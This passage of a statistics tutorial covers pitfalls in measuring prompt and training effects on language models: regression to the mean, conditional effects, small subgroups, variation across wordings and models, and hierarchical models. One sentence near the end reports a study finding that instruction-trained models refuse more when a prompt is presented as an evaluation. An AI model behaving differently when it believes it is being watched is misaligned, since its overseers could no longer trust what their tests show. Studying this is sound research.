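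| Result of first control run | Problems | Solved under treatment | Solved in a fresh control run | Effect using first control run | Effect using fresh control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30 | 9 | 4.5 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Solved | 20 | 17 | 15.5 | −0.15 | +0.075 |

The instruction helps in both groups, but reusing the first control run doubles its apparent benefit on hard problems and makes it look harmful on easy ones. Even if the instruction did nothing, reusing that run would produce apparent effects of +0.15 on hard problems and −0.225 on easy ones.

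The remedy is to choose problems using one set of runs, then make fresh runs in both conditions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) did something similar when it tested whether guidance from Opus, a large Anthropic model, made the smaller Haiku fail problems it had already solved. Haiku did fail many of these on two hard benchmarks, but reruns without guidance showed that this was mainly because Haiku was inconsistent. A team can also choose hard problems without running the model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) scored 1,280 engineering items by features of the items themselves and selected about the top 10% before calling any model.

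Xu and colleagues measured how large the false effect can be by comparing an untrained model with itself. The model failed 25 competition problems on all 128 attempts at each. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them exactly once, so a common measure of newly acquired ability gave a score of 28% with no training. Requiring two correct answers would have reduced that score to zero, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still gave 5.8%. Xu and colleagues instead combined eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline and tested each problem against it.

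*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the same pattern in two pairs of models. Items with low initial accuracy mostly improved, and items with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. The paper argues that regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because the subjects that got worse differed between model families.

### Effects that differ between problems

Even a correctly estimated average can hide large differences between problems. Suppose "check your answer before finishing" raises the success rate on hard problems from 20% to 40%, but lowers it on easy problems from 80% to 60% because the model abandons correct answers. With equal numbers of each, the ATE is zero. A team that looked only at the average would drop the instruction, when they should use it on the hard problems.

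The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the average among problems that share some feature W:

τ(w) = E[Y1 − Y0 | W = w]

In this example, τ(hard) = +0.20 and τ(easy) = −0.20. As with other adjustments, the feature must be something the treatment can't change, such as the topic.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrases benchmark problems without changing their answers, then counts gains and losses separately. A gain is a problem that the model fails in the original wording but solves in another, and a loss is the reverse. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 25% of runs regardless of wording, and fails the original, it has a 94% chance of solving at least one of ten rephrasings.

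Effects can also differ because success rates can't go above 100%. Suppose an instruction doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on every problem. A success rate of 50% then rises to 67%, but a rate of 95% rises only to 97.4%, and a rate of 5% to 9.5%. The average effect in percentage points would be much smaller on an easy benchmark or in a stronger model. Whether the effect differs between problems therefore depends on whether the team measures it in percentage points or odds.

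*A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a proposal for studying model internals, applies conditional effects to model components. The treatment is the component running normally, and the control is the same model with the component switched off. The researcher groups the prompts by features such as sentence structure or length, then averages the difference in the model's output within each group. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a component has an average effect of 0.3, but 0.9 on complex sentences and 0 on simple ones, which would happen if a third of the prompts were complex. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the component has a modest effect on every prompt.

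### Fifty problems are too few to split

If the team divides its 50 problems evenly into five topics, each topic has ten problems. The standard error for a topic is √(0.2256/10) = 0.15, so the minimum detectable effect is 42 percentage points. At the team's rate of disagreement, a group of ten has less than a 2% chance of containing the six discordant pairs that the exact McNemar test needs. Luettgau and colleagues' rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 data points per group.

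Even if the instruction worked equally well on every topic, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five estimates would be about 35 points on average. The team could easily report that the instruction helps with geometry and harms algebra when neither is true.

Testing whether two effects differ takes more data than testing whether one exists. The team needs about 123 problems to detect an average effect of 12 points, but about 490 to detect a 12-point difference between the effects on two halves of the set.

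### One wording is a sample of one

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a similar problem with words, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley retell his thought experiment in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Suppose people do a task equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests many people on a few of each and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. Another uses different words and finds the opposite. Both results are correct for the words tested, but each experimenter wrongly generalises to all nouns and verbs. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, two common tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

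Ball and colleagues found large differences between wordings when they asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. Each figure came from 500 lists and has a margin of error of about 4 points, which accounts only for the choice of lists.

The same applies to the team's instruction. In an earlier example, five ways of asking for a check had effects from −0.02 to +0.12. If these were exact, the standard deviation between wordings would be 0.055. For the general effect of asking for a check, the squared standard error then has another term:

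SE² = 0.055²/W + 0.2256/n

where W is the number of wordings and each problem gets one of them. With one wording and 50 problems, the standard error is 0.087. With one wording and 5,000 problems it is still 0.055, because more problems don't reduce the error from the choice of wording. If the team instead gave ten of its 50 problems to each of five wordings, the standard error would be 0.071, with no extra labels.

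Messing shows that when researchers ignore this term, collecting more data can make their intervals less reliable. Simulations with votes from Chatbot Arena tested how often 95% intervals based on one judge model and one wording of its instructions contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for a single setup.

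A team needs quite a few wordings to estimate how much results vary between them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a single wording measures only the variation between runs, and that even three wordings give an imprecise estimate. If wording effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.055 estimated from five wordings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.16.

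A single model is also a sample of one. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. They divided the variation in the results by source:

| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
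| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The number of ideas depends more on the combination of prompt and model than on the prompt itself, so a prompt that leads one model to produce more ideas may well have the opposite effect on another. Some prompts were meant to change the result, such as one that gave the model a creative persona, so the 36% isn't the effect of rewording alone. The study also used only one object, so it can't show how much the results depend on the task.

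When the treatment changes a model's training, each training run is also only one sample. Xu and colleagues compared how many problems a model lost and gained after training on its own answers. With one method, the ratio of losses to gains ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the random seed, so a single training run could have shown either a net gain or a net loss.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed-effects or multilevel model, estimates these sources of variation together. For valid and invalid solutions, it could be

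log odds of success = α + a(i) + e(m) + (β + b(i) + c(w) + d(m)) × T

Here i is the problem, w the wording and m the language model. The terms a(i) and e(m) account for differences in problem difficulty and model strength. β is the average effect in log odds, and b(i), c(w) and d(m) are how much the effect differs for a particular problem, wording or model. The team assumes that each set of terms comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve from the data. To report the effect in percentage points, the team converts the predictions back to probabilities and averages them.

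This approach also improves estimates for small groups through *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, here +0.12. Suppose the effect on ten geometry problems is +0.40, with a standard error of 0.15, and true effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight on the group's own result is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.1, so the pooled estimate is 0.12 + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.12) = +0.15. Partial pooling keeps the team from relying too heavily on the +0.40, but the team still has data from only ten geometry problems.

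*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) used a hierarchical model to estimate how formatting changes affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images. It treated each combination of model and dataset as a draw from a larger population. Labelling the options with capital letters instead of lower-case ones raised accuracy by 6 points, and using double brackets instead of single ones lowered it by 6 points.

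Such an analysis can still leave out the variation that matters most, which is how the effect differs between problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes random intercepts, which let items differ in difficulty, from random slopes, which let the effect differ between items. In the formula above, a(i) is an intercept and b(i) is a slope. Without b(i), the analysis assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every problem in log odds, and the interval for β can be much too narrow when there are many runs per problem.

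*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) estimated that presenting a prompt as an evaluation multiplied the odds of refusal by a factor 1.9 times as large in an instruction-trained model as in the comparison model (95% interval 1.5 to 2.6). It included only intercepts for its items, not slopes, so the true uncertainty about new items could be wider than this interval. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained 72 models to study how learning one language affects learning another, and treated both the models and the test items as sampled. It also gave the items intercepts but no slopes, so its intervals allow for new training runs better than for new items.

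Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six different harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, they no longer separated any of the pairs.

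Researchers disagree about whether to treat language models as sampled too. Messing treats them as fixed, because researchers usually choose particular models on purpose, while Haase and colleagues treat them as sampled to divide up the variation. A claim about language models in general requires treating them as sampled, but the 12 models in Haase and colleagues' study weren't a random sample, and some came from the same family. The estimated variation between them may therefore be a poor guide to how a new model would respond.
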